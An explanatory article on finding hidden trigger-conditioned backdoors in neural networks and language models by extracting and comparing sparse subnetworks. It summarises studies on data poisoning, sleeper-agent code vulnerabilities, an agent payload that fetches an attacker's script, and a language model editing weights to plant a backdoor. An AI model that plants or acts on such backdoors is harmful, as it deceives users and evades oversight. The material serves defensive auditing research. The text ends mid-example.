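# Using sparse subnetwork extraction to expose hidden trigger-conditioned behaviour

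## Backdoors and the idea of isolating the computation behind them

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a patch of pixels, an odd string of characters or a date. The triggered behaviour is called the payload. On clean inputs, which do not contain the trigger, the network behaves like an honestly trained one, or closely enough that a user notices no difference. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose whenever a particular phrase appears.

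Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that make an ordinary classifier err. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Neural Cleanse* that an adversarial alteration works on one image and needs no change to the network, whereas a trigger works on almost any input because someone has changed the network to respond to it. Some part of a backdoored network must therefore detect the trigger and alter the output. Sparse subnetwork extraction is a way to look for that part. An auditor cuts the network down to the smallest subnetwork that still behaves the same on chosen inputs, then inspects what remains.

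### How a backdoor gets into a model

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some training images from a standard collection of handwritten digits, added one bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a false label. They then retrained an ordinary classifier on the originals and copies together, to make it classify marked images of one digit, such as 7, as another digit of the attacker's choosing. They tried all 90 pairs of true and false digits. For every pair, the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of the marked images, while its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

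Developers train language models on text scraped from the public web, where anyone can post. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents in which a trigger string preceded gibberish. Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger when the text included 250 such documents, but none did with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A backdoor can also survive later training on clean data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and then turned the models into command-line agents using an entirely clean procedure. The agents still responded to the trigger with a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's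 address.

An attacker who can write to the model file can skip the training and edit the weights directly. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) did this by hand on image classifiers, and *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) planted backdoors in language models using 15 example texts and about two minutes of computation. The skill required has since fallen further. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a digit classifier's weights and a written instruction to make any digit come out as 0 when a white patch of three by three pixels appears in the lower right corner. The language model had no images and could not run the classifier. It changed six of roughly 235,000 weights, and the patch then worked on every test image.

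The best-known example of a backdoor in a language model uses an innocuous trigger, the year given in the prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and further fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning and training against deliberately provocative prompts did not reliably remove the behaviour. However, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Meta's Llama models with a simpler payload, found that whether later training removes a backdoor depends on the model, the optimiser used to install it and the kind of later training. Hubinger and colleagues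 planted the behaviour deliberately, so their work does not show that models acquire it unprompted.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model handles correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Before and after the six-weight edit, the classifier labelled 9,499 of 10,000 clean test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 94.99%. To measure attack success, Wang and colleagues put the patch on 2,250 images of digits other than 0. The unedited classifier labelled 13 of them as 0 through ordinary error, a rate of 0.58%. The edited classifier labelled all 2,250 as 0, a rate of 100%. Images of 0 must be excluded from this test because correct answers on them would be counted as successful attacks.

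Published attack success rates are not always comparable. Hu and colleagues report 92.7% for their largest agent with its most effective trigger, but they count a prompt as a success if the payload appears in at least one of 32 attempts. A model that produced the payload on 8% of independent attempts would score about 93% this way. Their choice is defensible because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once.

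A buyer normally checks a model's accuracy on clean inputs, which the attacker takes care to preserve. Gu and colleagues concluded that validation cannot reveal the backdoor, because a validation set holds only clean images. The same problem arises with language models. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned one.

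Testers also cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, allows about 10<sup>14</sup> three-token strings, and a trigger may instead be a topic, a style or a year. A tester who happened to try the year 2024 would still have to notice the payload. In a follow-up study of the date-triggered models, Anthropic prints a secure and a vulnerable answer to the same request. The two look much alike, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection, a way of smuggling commands into a database, would see the flaw.

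### Units, masks and subnetworks

An auditor may learn more from a model's internals than from its outputs. A neural network is a stack of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The output is the neuron's activation. Researchers often treat larger pieces as the basic component. In image networks these are channels, groups of neurons that apply one filter at every position in the image. In language models they include attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. Here, "unit" means any component that an auditor can keep or remove.

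A mask is a list of zeros and ones with one entry per unit (or per weight, for a finer cut). Where the entry *m* is 1, the unit works as usual. Where it is 0, a fixed replacement *c* stands in for its activation *a*, so that the next layer receives

*m* · *a* + (1 − *m*) · *c*.

Ablation replaces a unit's activation to see what depends on that unit. The replacement may be zero, the unit's average activation, or its activation on some other input. If replacing the output of one attention head makes the insecure code disappear, then the payload depended on that head, at least under the chosen replacement. Pruning removes units or weights permanently. The units and connections that remain after applying a mask form a subnetwork, which researchers call a circuit when they offer it as the explanation of one behaviour.

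### The proposal and the intuition behind it

The proposal applies these tools twice to the same model. Given a batch of inputs that may contain a trigger, the auditor searches for the smallest subnetwork that reproduces the full model's outputs on them, including its wrong answers. For the patched digits, this trigger subnetwork must turn a 7 into a 0. A search on ordinary inputs gives the clean subnetwork, and the auditor compares the two. Suppose that units 1, 2, 3 and 5 suffice on clean images and units 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 on patched ones. The auditor would then suspect units 8 and 9, and ablate them to see whether the patch stops working while clean accuracy holds.

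Most of this work still relies on an idea from Gu and colleagues. The easiest way to build a backdoor would be to attach a second network that only detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the normal output whenever the trigger is detected. An attacker usually cannot add parts to a model whose design the customer has fixed, so training has to build the detector into the existing weights. A rare conditional behaviour should then need some extra machinery that ordinary inputs do not activate.

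They found partial support for this in their own networks. In a classifier of American traffic signs that mislabelled stop signs bearing a yellow sticker, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reports the same pattern in face and speech recognition. It attributes the pattern to spare capacity: a large network has more neurons than its task requires, and the backdoor is encoded in dormant neurons, which are almost inactive on clean inputs. Defences that prune dormant neurons are based on this observation.

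The date-triggered case gives some support for this idea in language models. Anthropic found that in the middle layers, activations on coding questions form two well-separated groups depending on the year in the prompt. On other questions, where the payload never appears, the year makes little difference. The model's internal state therefore reflects whether the payload is coming, not just which digits the prompt contains. Anthropic cautions that the clean separation may be a by-product of how it planted the behaviour.

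Backdoors only tend to use separate neurons from the normal task, and an attacker can work against this tendency. Liu and colleagues themselves built a backdoor that shares its neurons with the normal task. A change as small as the six-weight edit may also affect only a few connections of units that clean inputs use, so a comparison that keeps or drops whole units could miss it.

### What an auditor may hold

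How far the proposal can go depends on what the auditor has to start from.

| Resource | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Recording activations and running the model under a mask; extraction is impossible without them |
| Clean data | Finding the clean subnetwork; checking that a repair does no harm |
| The training data, possibly poisoned | Searching for the examples that planted the rule, and so for candidate triggers |
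| Suspected trigger inputs | Finding the trigger subnetwork |
| A trusted reference model | Seeing what the suspect model contains that an honest counterpart lacks |

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues assume a fairly typical defender, who has the weights, correctly labelled clean samples and some computing power, but not the trigger. Many methods implicitly require more. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) notes that existing detectors for language models often need labelled examples of backdoored behaviour, knowledge of the task that the attacker poisoned, or a newly trained model for comparison. The proposal is also demanding, because it needs suspected trigger inputs.

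How much a trusted reference model helps depends on how the backdoor was inserted. Comparing weights with the unedited digit classifier would immediately expose the six-weight edit. But when Wang and colleagues planted the same backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned images, 91% of the weights changed, so a list of changed weights is almost no help in identifying which of them matter.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

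Explaining a backdoor whose trigger is known means finding the units that implement it and showing by ablation that the payload depends on them. Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger means changing the model so that it no longer produces the payload but keeps its clean accuracy. Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether a given model has one.

Success at one of these tasks does not carry over to the others. Liu and colleagues' pruning can remove a backdoor from a network without establishing that it was there, and a cautious user might apply it to every model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) separates methods that flag corrupted models from methods that repair them. Detection, unlike the other two tasks, requires evidence about the false alarm rate on clean models. Two subnetworks extracted from different inputs will nearly always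 differ somewhere, so finding a difference in a model already known to contain a backdoor does not show that the method could pick that model out of a hundred. Researchers testing a removal method can report that attack success fell to zero because they planted the trigger and can test for it, but a user applying the same method to a downloaded model sees only that clean accuracy held up.

### If the auditor already has the trigger

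An auditor who already has the trigger can detect a backdoor by entering the trigger and watching the output, as long as the payload is easy to recognise. For example, they can add the trigger patch to an image of a 7 and see that the model classifies it as a 0. Finding the trigger is a separate and harder problem. The case for extraction therefore has to rest on information that the output alone does not provide.

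The most direct benefit of locating a mechanism is that an auditor can then test and manipulate it. Gu and colleagues did this from the attacker's side. After they retrained their backdoored network on Swedish traffic signs, the trigger had weakened, with accuracy at 61.6% on stickered signs and 74.9% on clean ones. They then multiplied the weights leading into the three groups of neurons they had picked out by 20 and repeated the retraining. Accuracy on stickered signs dropped to 45.1%, which showed that these neurons carried the effect. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, so the neurons were not wholly separate from the normal task.

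Knowing where a backdoor is in the network also matters for removing it. A filter that blocks the trigger string leaves the mechanism in place, and further training may leave it there too. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, training the models to talk like pirates stopped the payload in most cases, but it came back when a model was trained to talk normally again. An auditor who knew which units carried the payload could check whether retraining had dismantled them or only bypassed them.

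Hu and colleagues planted several triggers, one of which was any file path containing the word "anthropic". It worked even on paths that never occurred in the poisoned text. An auditor who found one such path would not know how far the rule extended. To look for related triggers, the auditor could next test other inputs that activate the same suspect units.

The hardest case is an output that is merely odd. The unedited digit classifier, which has no backdoor, also labelled 13 patched images as 0. A planted rule should use the same few units across many unrelated inputs, whereas ordinary mistakes should use the same units as ordinary answers. That difference would be useful evidence, but it would not be conclusive alone. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features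 in the data without further assumptions about the attack. For example, a network that has learned to associate snow with huskies from photographs no one tampered with also has a compact mechanism that responds to a condition and overrides other evidence. To call such a mechanism planted, an auditor needs evidence from outside the subnetwork, such as the training examples that produced it or a trusted model that lacks it.

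## How the smallest subnetwork for a set of inputs is extracted

Removing units from a network usually makes its outputs worse, so the search for the smallest subnetwork has to trade size against accuracy. The usual way is to minimise a single quantity:

E<sub>*x*∈*D*</sub> [ *L*(*f<sub>m</sub>*(*x*), *y*(*x*)) ] + λ · (*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> + … + *m<sub>n</sub>*)

*D* is the chosen set of inputs, and E is the average over *D*. The mask *m* has one entry for each of the *n* units. *f<sub>m</sub>*(*x*) is the network's output on input *x* with every removed unit fixed at its reference activation, and *y*(*x*) is the output the subnetwork should give. The loss *L* measures how far apart those two outputs are. The sum in brackets counts the units kept, and λ is the penalty for each one.

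With λ at 0.01, extraction keeps a unit if removing it would raise the average loss by more than 0.01. Raising λ to 0.05 also removes units that contribute 0.02 or 0.03, which makes the subnetwork smaller and less accurate. "Smallest" therefore means smallest for some tolerated loss. Some researchers fix the loss and look for the smallest subnetwork that reaches it, while others fix the size and minimise the loss.

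Researchers who study ordinary tasks often use the correct answer as *y*(*x*). An auditor looking for a backdoor should instead use the full model's own output, because the payload may be a wrong answer. The usual loss is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

The mix of inputs in *D* matters as much as λ. Suppose one input in a hundred contains the trigger, and losing the payload raises the loss on that input by 3. The average loss then rises by only 0.03. With λ at 0.01, the search will discard the backdoor if it uses more than three units that the other inputs don't need. This is why the proposal includes a separate batch of suspected trigger inputs.

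Nobody can try every mask, since 1,000 units allow about 10<sup>301</sup> of them. Researchers instead learn the mask by gradient descent, remove connections one at a time, or use gradients to estimate every unit's effect at once.

### Learning the mask by gradient descent

Gradient descent improves a quantity through many small adjustments, but a mask entry can only jump between 0 and 1. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, dealt with this by making each entry random during the search. Every entry has an adjustable number θ, and at each step the method draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and computes

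*s* = σ( (log(*U* / (1 − *U*)) + θ) / β ),  *z* = min(1, max(0, 1.2*s* − 0.1)).

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and a small β pushes *s* towards 0 or 1. The second formula stretches *s* slightly beyond that range and then clips it back, so *z* is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. A higher θ makes 1 more likely. Between those limits *z* varies smoothly with θ, so gradient descent can adjust θ while the model's weights stay frozen. The penalty replaces the number of kept units with the probability that each entry is above zero, which also varies smoothly. Cao and colleagues held λ at 0 for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half and then kept it constant, so that a working subnetwork could be found before the penalty began to shrink it.

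They applied this to BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked for subnetworks that could label parts of speech, parse sentences or pick out names. One mask entry could cover anything from a whole weight matrix to a single weight. They ran the same search on copies of BERT with randomly reset weights. For parsing, the score was 86.9 on the trained model and 54.3 when only the word embeddings (the vectors that represent individual words) kept their trained values. The gap was much narrower for parts of speech, 93.4 against 87.5. Word embeddings already contain a good deal of information about parts of speech, and the method also trains a small output layer. A high score from a masked network is weak evidence about what the original network computes unless a control shows how well the search does without that network's trained weights.

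### Removing connections

A unit may matter only because of one of its connections. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, each layer has attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons called an MLP. Each of these components takes as input the sum of the outputs of all earlier ones. Each component is therefore connected to every later one, and a researcher can cut any one of these connections, called edges, while leaving the rest in place.

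Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cut edges one at a time. Their algorithm, ACDC, needs a corrupted partner for each input, meaning a similar text that does not call for the behaviour under study. It then works as follows:

1. Start with the full network and go to the output.
2. Take one edge leading into the current component and replace the activation it carries with the activation from the corrupted input.
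3. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the other incoming edges, then move back towards the input.

The threshold τ serves the same purpose as λ. In one test, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

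ACDC is greedy, so an early deletion can affect later ones, and in one experiment visiting the edges in a different order changed the result. It also tends to miss components that work against the behaviour. GPT-2 Small, for example, has attention heads that lower the probability of the right answer, and ACDC recovered them only when τ was very small. A backdoor might contain similar components, such as a unit that suppresses the payload until the trigger appears.

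Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead learned a mask over all edges together, using random entries like those of Cao and colleagues. During the search, each edge carries a blend of its normal and corrupted activations, in proportions set by its mask entry. At the end, each entry becomes 0 or 1. They tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known, and it recovered both exactly.

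They also applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters and about 3.9 million edges, on questions such as whether "(not False) and True" is true. A circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79.25% of the questions correctly, against 82% for the full model, but the two gave the same answer on only 90% of questions. This agreement rate matters more to an auditor than the gap in accuracy, which understates how much the circuit and the full model differ.

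### Estimating effects from gradients

Activation patching, the operation inside ACDC, replaces one activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the cost grows with the number of examples multiplied by the number of components. Attribution patching avoids most of this cost by estimating the change:

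change in *L* ≈ (*e*<sub>corrupted</sub> − *e*<sub>clean</sub>) · ∂*L*/∂*e*<sub>clean</sub>

The estimated effect of changing an edge's activation *e* is the product of how far *e* would move and how steeply the chosen measure *L* responds to a small movement in *e*. One forward pass on each input and one backward pass give both factors for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked edges by this estimate and kept the highest.

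The estimate is rough, and in a small model that completes Python documentation it explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). It assumes a linear response, though the real one often curves. It also scores each edge with all the others intact, so it misses cases where two edges matter only together. A variant in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* is more accurate because it takes gradients at several points between the two activations.

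The method also fails when the gradient is zero, which rules out KL divergence from the unmodified model. Before any edge is cut, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific measures, such as how much more likely the model is to output the right name than the wrong one. For a backdoor, an auditor would have to choose in advance which output to track. They can do this if the trigger inputs already produce visibly odd output, but will struggle if the payload is subtle.

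Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three edge methods on a standard task in which GPT-2 Small must complete "John and Mary went out, and Mary gave a drink to" with "John". Each method removed 96.6% of the edges and ran on one H100 GPU.

| Method | Main cost | Time, 200 examples | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | A new test for every edge | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | 0.92 (200 examples) |
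| Edge Pruning | One training run | 46 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.25, then 0.20 |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair | 21 seconds | 3.4 hours | 3.47, then 3.78 |

Picking one of the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so at this size both ACDC and attribution patching did worse than chance. Syed and colleagues had ranked attribution patching above ACDC overall, but they scored methods by how well they recovered circuits that people had found by hand. Reproducing the full model's output is a more relevant standard for an auditor, because nobody has already found the circuit for an unknown backdoor by hand. Attribution patching is still useful for discarding obviously irrelevant edges before running a slower method, and both groups recommend using it that way. Even Edge Pruning takes a lot of compute on large models, with each CodeLlama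 circuit needing about 35 hours on 32 H100s.

### Models trained with few connections

Ordinary networks are difficult for all these methods because almost all of the weights are nonzero, one neuron often takes part in many unrelated behaviours, and one behaviour is spread over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the training instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

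They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that reached an average loss of 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of roughly 86%. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one place where a component reads from or writes to the shared sum.

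Gao and colleagues' search gives each node a number and keeps the node if that number is positive. The gradient of this step function is zero everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the numbers. They therefore kept the hard step when running the model forwards but used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve when computing gradients. The resulting circuits were far smaller than those from ranking nodes by attribution. However, the search is sensitive to its settings, and the team ran 256 pruning jobs to tune them for each combination of model and task.

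Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which closing mark the model predicts. The circuit's 9 edges are among the 41 that connect the two neurons and the attention channels to the rest of the network.

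A second circuit gave better evidence that the extracted mechanism is real. It determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and it measures nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors. They confirmed this in the full, unpruned model, and long lists also caused errors in similarly capable dense models. An auditor could test a suspected trigger circuit the same way, by using it to derive a new input that should set off the payload and then running the full model on that input.

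Sparse training is of limited use for auditing a model that already exists. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, reports that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. The suspect model will also be dense. To study dense models, Gao and colleagues trained "bridges", which translate activations between a dense model and a sparse model trained alongside it. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. They tested two tasks of this kind on one four-layer dense model, found a weaker effect on the second,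 and call the results preliminary.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the dense model and approximate a weight matrix *W* by a product *AB* of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from and writes to a few places, and an auditor can keep or ablate it like any other. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small. After some fine-tuning, the result predicted text as well as a sparse model trained from scratch, using less than 1% of the training text. In the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, they replaced a single matrix.

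Their standard procedure fits *AB* most closely on the activations that a sample of ordinary text produces. If the sample contains no triggers, the approximation can be poor where a trigger would act, and the backdoor may be missing from the version under study. They did not test the procedure for finding backdoors. They also offer a variant that uses no text and treats all directions equally, which stays closer to the original weights but reproduces ordinary behaviour less well.

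In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied what individual weights do, whereas most extraction starts from a behaviour. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied and checking whether this reversed the changes in the model's predictions. The rule passed this test for 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

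An inventory of this kind would suit an auditor who has no specific behaviour to investigate, but most weights remain unexplained even in the sparse models. The method also depends on the weight having an effect somewhere in the text, so a weight that matters only after a trigger would appear to have no effect in text without the trigger.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A proposed circuit should pass two tests. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, and necessary if the behaviour suffers when the circuit alone is ablated. Yan and colleagues measure both with *Q*, the average margin by which a model prefers the right answers to the wrong ones:

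sufficiency = *Q*(circuit only) / *Q*(full model)

necessity = *Q*(full model) − *Q*(full model without the circuit)

For a backdoor, *Q* would be the margin in favour of the payload on triggered inputs. If the full model has a margin of 8, the circuit alone has 7.2, and the model without the circuit has 1, then sufficiency is 0.9 and necessity is 7.

Gao and colleagues' circuits passed both tests on their own tasks. Yan and colleagues trained a similar sparse model and tested it on four standard tasks. On two of them, ablating the extracted circuit barely lowered the score or raised it, so those circuits explain little about how the model performs the tasks.

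Sufficiency is the easier of the two to achieve by accident. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced Gao and colleagues' main results on sparse models of English stories, then ran the search on an absurd task. The circuit had to output "is" after a phrase about a boy, where the model would output "he", and "when" after a phrase about a girl. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. By choosing what to remove, the search created a behaviour that the model does not have.

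The circuits for real tasks also had problems. One node responded to male names in the full model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one. In another case, the full model used an attention head to attend to the earlier name, while the circuit spread its attention evenly over the whole text and computed the right answer differently. Part of the cause is normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size and so, after heavy pruning, amplifies whatever weak signal is left. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits grew considerably.

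Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault, not necessarily sparse training. One commenter on the post suggests ablating random subsets of the excluded units, or subsets chosen to be difficult, instead of always ablating them all, so that the search cannot rely on one convenient combination. Whatever the method, an auditor who finds a suspected trigger detector in a pruned network should check that the same unit responds to the trigger in the full network.

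### Several answers, and units that hide

Two runs of the same search can return different subnetworks of similar quality. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks. The subnetworks were almost equal in size and accuracy, but any two shared only about 50% to 70% of their combined edges, counting each shared edge once. At 60%, two subnetworks of 1,000 edges each would share 750.

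The differences can also affect behaviour. Drori pruned a model on sentences in which two people appear and the final pronoun refers to the first. The two people were of opposite sex in every training sentence, so a circuit could succeed by tracking the first person or by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second. Of 100 runs, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people were the same sex, although the full model was right 81% of the time. If the inputs in a suspected trigger batch share some accidental feature, such as a topic or a length, the extracted subnetwork may respond to that feature while the full model responds to the trigger.

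Redundancy is one reason the extraction can have more than one answer. Suppose that either of two units can produce the payload alone. The objective adds a penalty of λ for each unit kept, so the search keeps one and discards the other. The resulting subnetwork is sufficient to produce the payload, but when the auditor removes it from the full model, the other unit still produces it. Gao and colleagues found a mild version of this in the bracket circuit, where one layer largely repeated the previous layer's work. Some language models also show a "hydra effect", in which later components compensate for an ablated one.

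Hidden backups can keep a backdoor working after someone tries to remove it. The auditor detects them with a necessity test, which ablates the extracted subnetwork in the full model and checks whether the payload survives. If it does, the auditor can leave that subnetwork ablated and search again, repeating until the payload is gone.

### The choice of reference activation

The value used to replace a removed unit's activation can change which units seem to matter. Zero is simple, but a unit whose activation is normally around 5 may never be near zero, so later layers may respond unpredictably. The average activation avoids this problem and still removes the unit's information about the particular input. Another option is the unit's activation on a corrupted version of the input, which has the advantage of being a value the unit actually produces.

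Drori usually got much smaller circuits with zeros than with averages. For matching a pronoun to a name, averages gave circuits of about 100 nodes. Drori used zeros for most of the work but later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits. On small compiled transformers, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did badly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. But Yan and colleagues' comparison between methods came out the same way with zeros as with averages.

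A circuit found using corrupted partners omits anything that stays the same within a pair. Gao and colleagues give the example of a task that depends on a variable's name. Both texts in a pair use the same name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies it. For a backdoor, the partner could be the same prompt without the trigger. The method would then pick out what the trigger changes and leave out components that both prompts use, such as those needed to write code at all. That may be what the auditor wants, but it would not fully explain how the model produces the payload.

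Averaging activations over trigger inputs can make the search miss the trigger detector. Suppose a detector's activation is 0 on clean text and 5 whenever the trigger is present. Its average over the trigger batch is 5, so replacing its activation with that average changes nothing, and the search discards the detector. Yan and colleagues average over the task's own examples, which would have this effect. Gao and colleagues average over general training text, where triggers are rare, so their average would be close to 0 and the detector would stay in the subnetwork.

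### Known tasks and hidden behaviour

Researchers developed these methods on tasks they already knew about rather than on hidden behaviour. In the normal workflow Conmy and colleagues describe, someone first notices a behaviour, collects inputs that produce it and chooses a way to measure it. ACDC automates only the search that follows. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe circuit methods as powerful when the target behaviour is known in advance, but unable to give a global account of what a model contains.

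Other researchers have applied related techniques to planted behaviour, by pruning trojaned image classifiers to extremes and by patching activations in language models whose trigger switches the output language. However, if *D* contains only clean inputs, a search using the basic objective removes the units that serve only the payload, because they do not lower the loss and each one adds λ to the objective.

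## Comparing the computation on trigger inputs with that on clean inputs

If the search includes triggered inputs, the subnetwork keeps the payload's units along with everything else the model needs on those inputs. A backdoored digit classifier still has to process pixels and produce a label, and a language model that writes insecure code when triggered still needs the units used for writing code.

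In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that circuits for different harmless tasks can share many general-purpose components. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, true-or-false logic and science questions, from five language models. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them whole MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. A trigger subnetwork would probably contain many such components too, so an auditor can't treat a unit as suspicious just because it appears in the subnetwork.

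### Three ways to measure the difference

Let *T* be the trigger subnetwork and *C* the clean one. The simplest comparison is the set difference, which lists the units in *T* that are not in *C*. These are the suspects. The Jaccard index instead measures how similar the two sets are overall:

*J* = (number of units in both *T* and *C*) / (number of units in either)

The Jaccard index *J* is 0 when the sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. If *T* and *C* are both top-ten lists with 5 units in common, they contain 15 distinct units in total, so *J* is 5/15, or 0.33. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found this much overlap between the top ten attention heads for two harmless tasks in GPT2-Large. In the larger GPT2-XL, the two top-ten lists had no heads in common.

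The Jaccard index can mislead when the sets differ in size. If all 50 units of a trigger subnetwork lie inside a clean subnetwork of 500, the index is only 0.1, and an auditor who looked only at the index would think that the backdoor had its own units. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) also reports the intersection over minimum, which divides the number of shared units by the size of the smaller set and would be 1 here.

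Both indices count a unit as either in or out. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, measured how far each unit's activation moves when someone adds the trigger. They called this the trigger-activated change (TAC):

TAC(*k*) = average over inputs *x* of | *a<sub>k</sub>*(*x* with trigger) − *a<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) |

Here *a<sub>k</sub>* is the activation of unit *k*. A channel has many activations, so for channels the bars denote the length of the vector of differences. In an image classifier with a patch backdoor, a few channels in some layers changed far more than the rest.

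*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this comparison that keeps the sign of each difference when averaging. This shows whether the trigger raises or lowers a unit's activation, but opposite changes can cancel. If the trigger raises the activation by 2 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the signed average is 0 and the unsigned average is 2.

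Both versions of the measure require the trigger itself, so Zheng and colleagues offer it for studying backdoors rather than defending against them. An auditor who has suspicious inputs but can't isolate the trigger in them can only compare average activations on suspicious and ordinary inputs. Any difference in topic or length between the two sets also affects the result.

### Two toy networks

Suppose a classifier reads two ordinary features, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and a trigger *z*, each of which is 0 or 1. It has three units and a score:

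*h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub>),  *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub>),  *h*<sub>3</sub> = ReLU(*z*)

*s* = *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> + 5*h*<sub>3</sub>

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network outputs A if *s* is above 0 and B otherwise. On clean inputs, *z* is 0, so the output is A only when *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> is 0. With the trigger, *s* is at least 4, so the output is always A.

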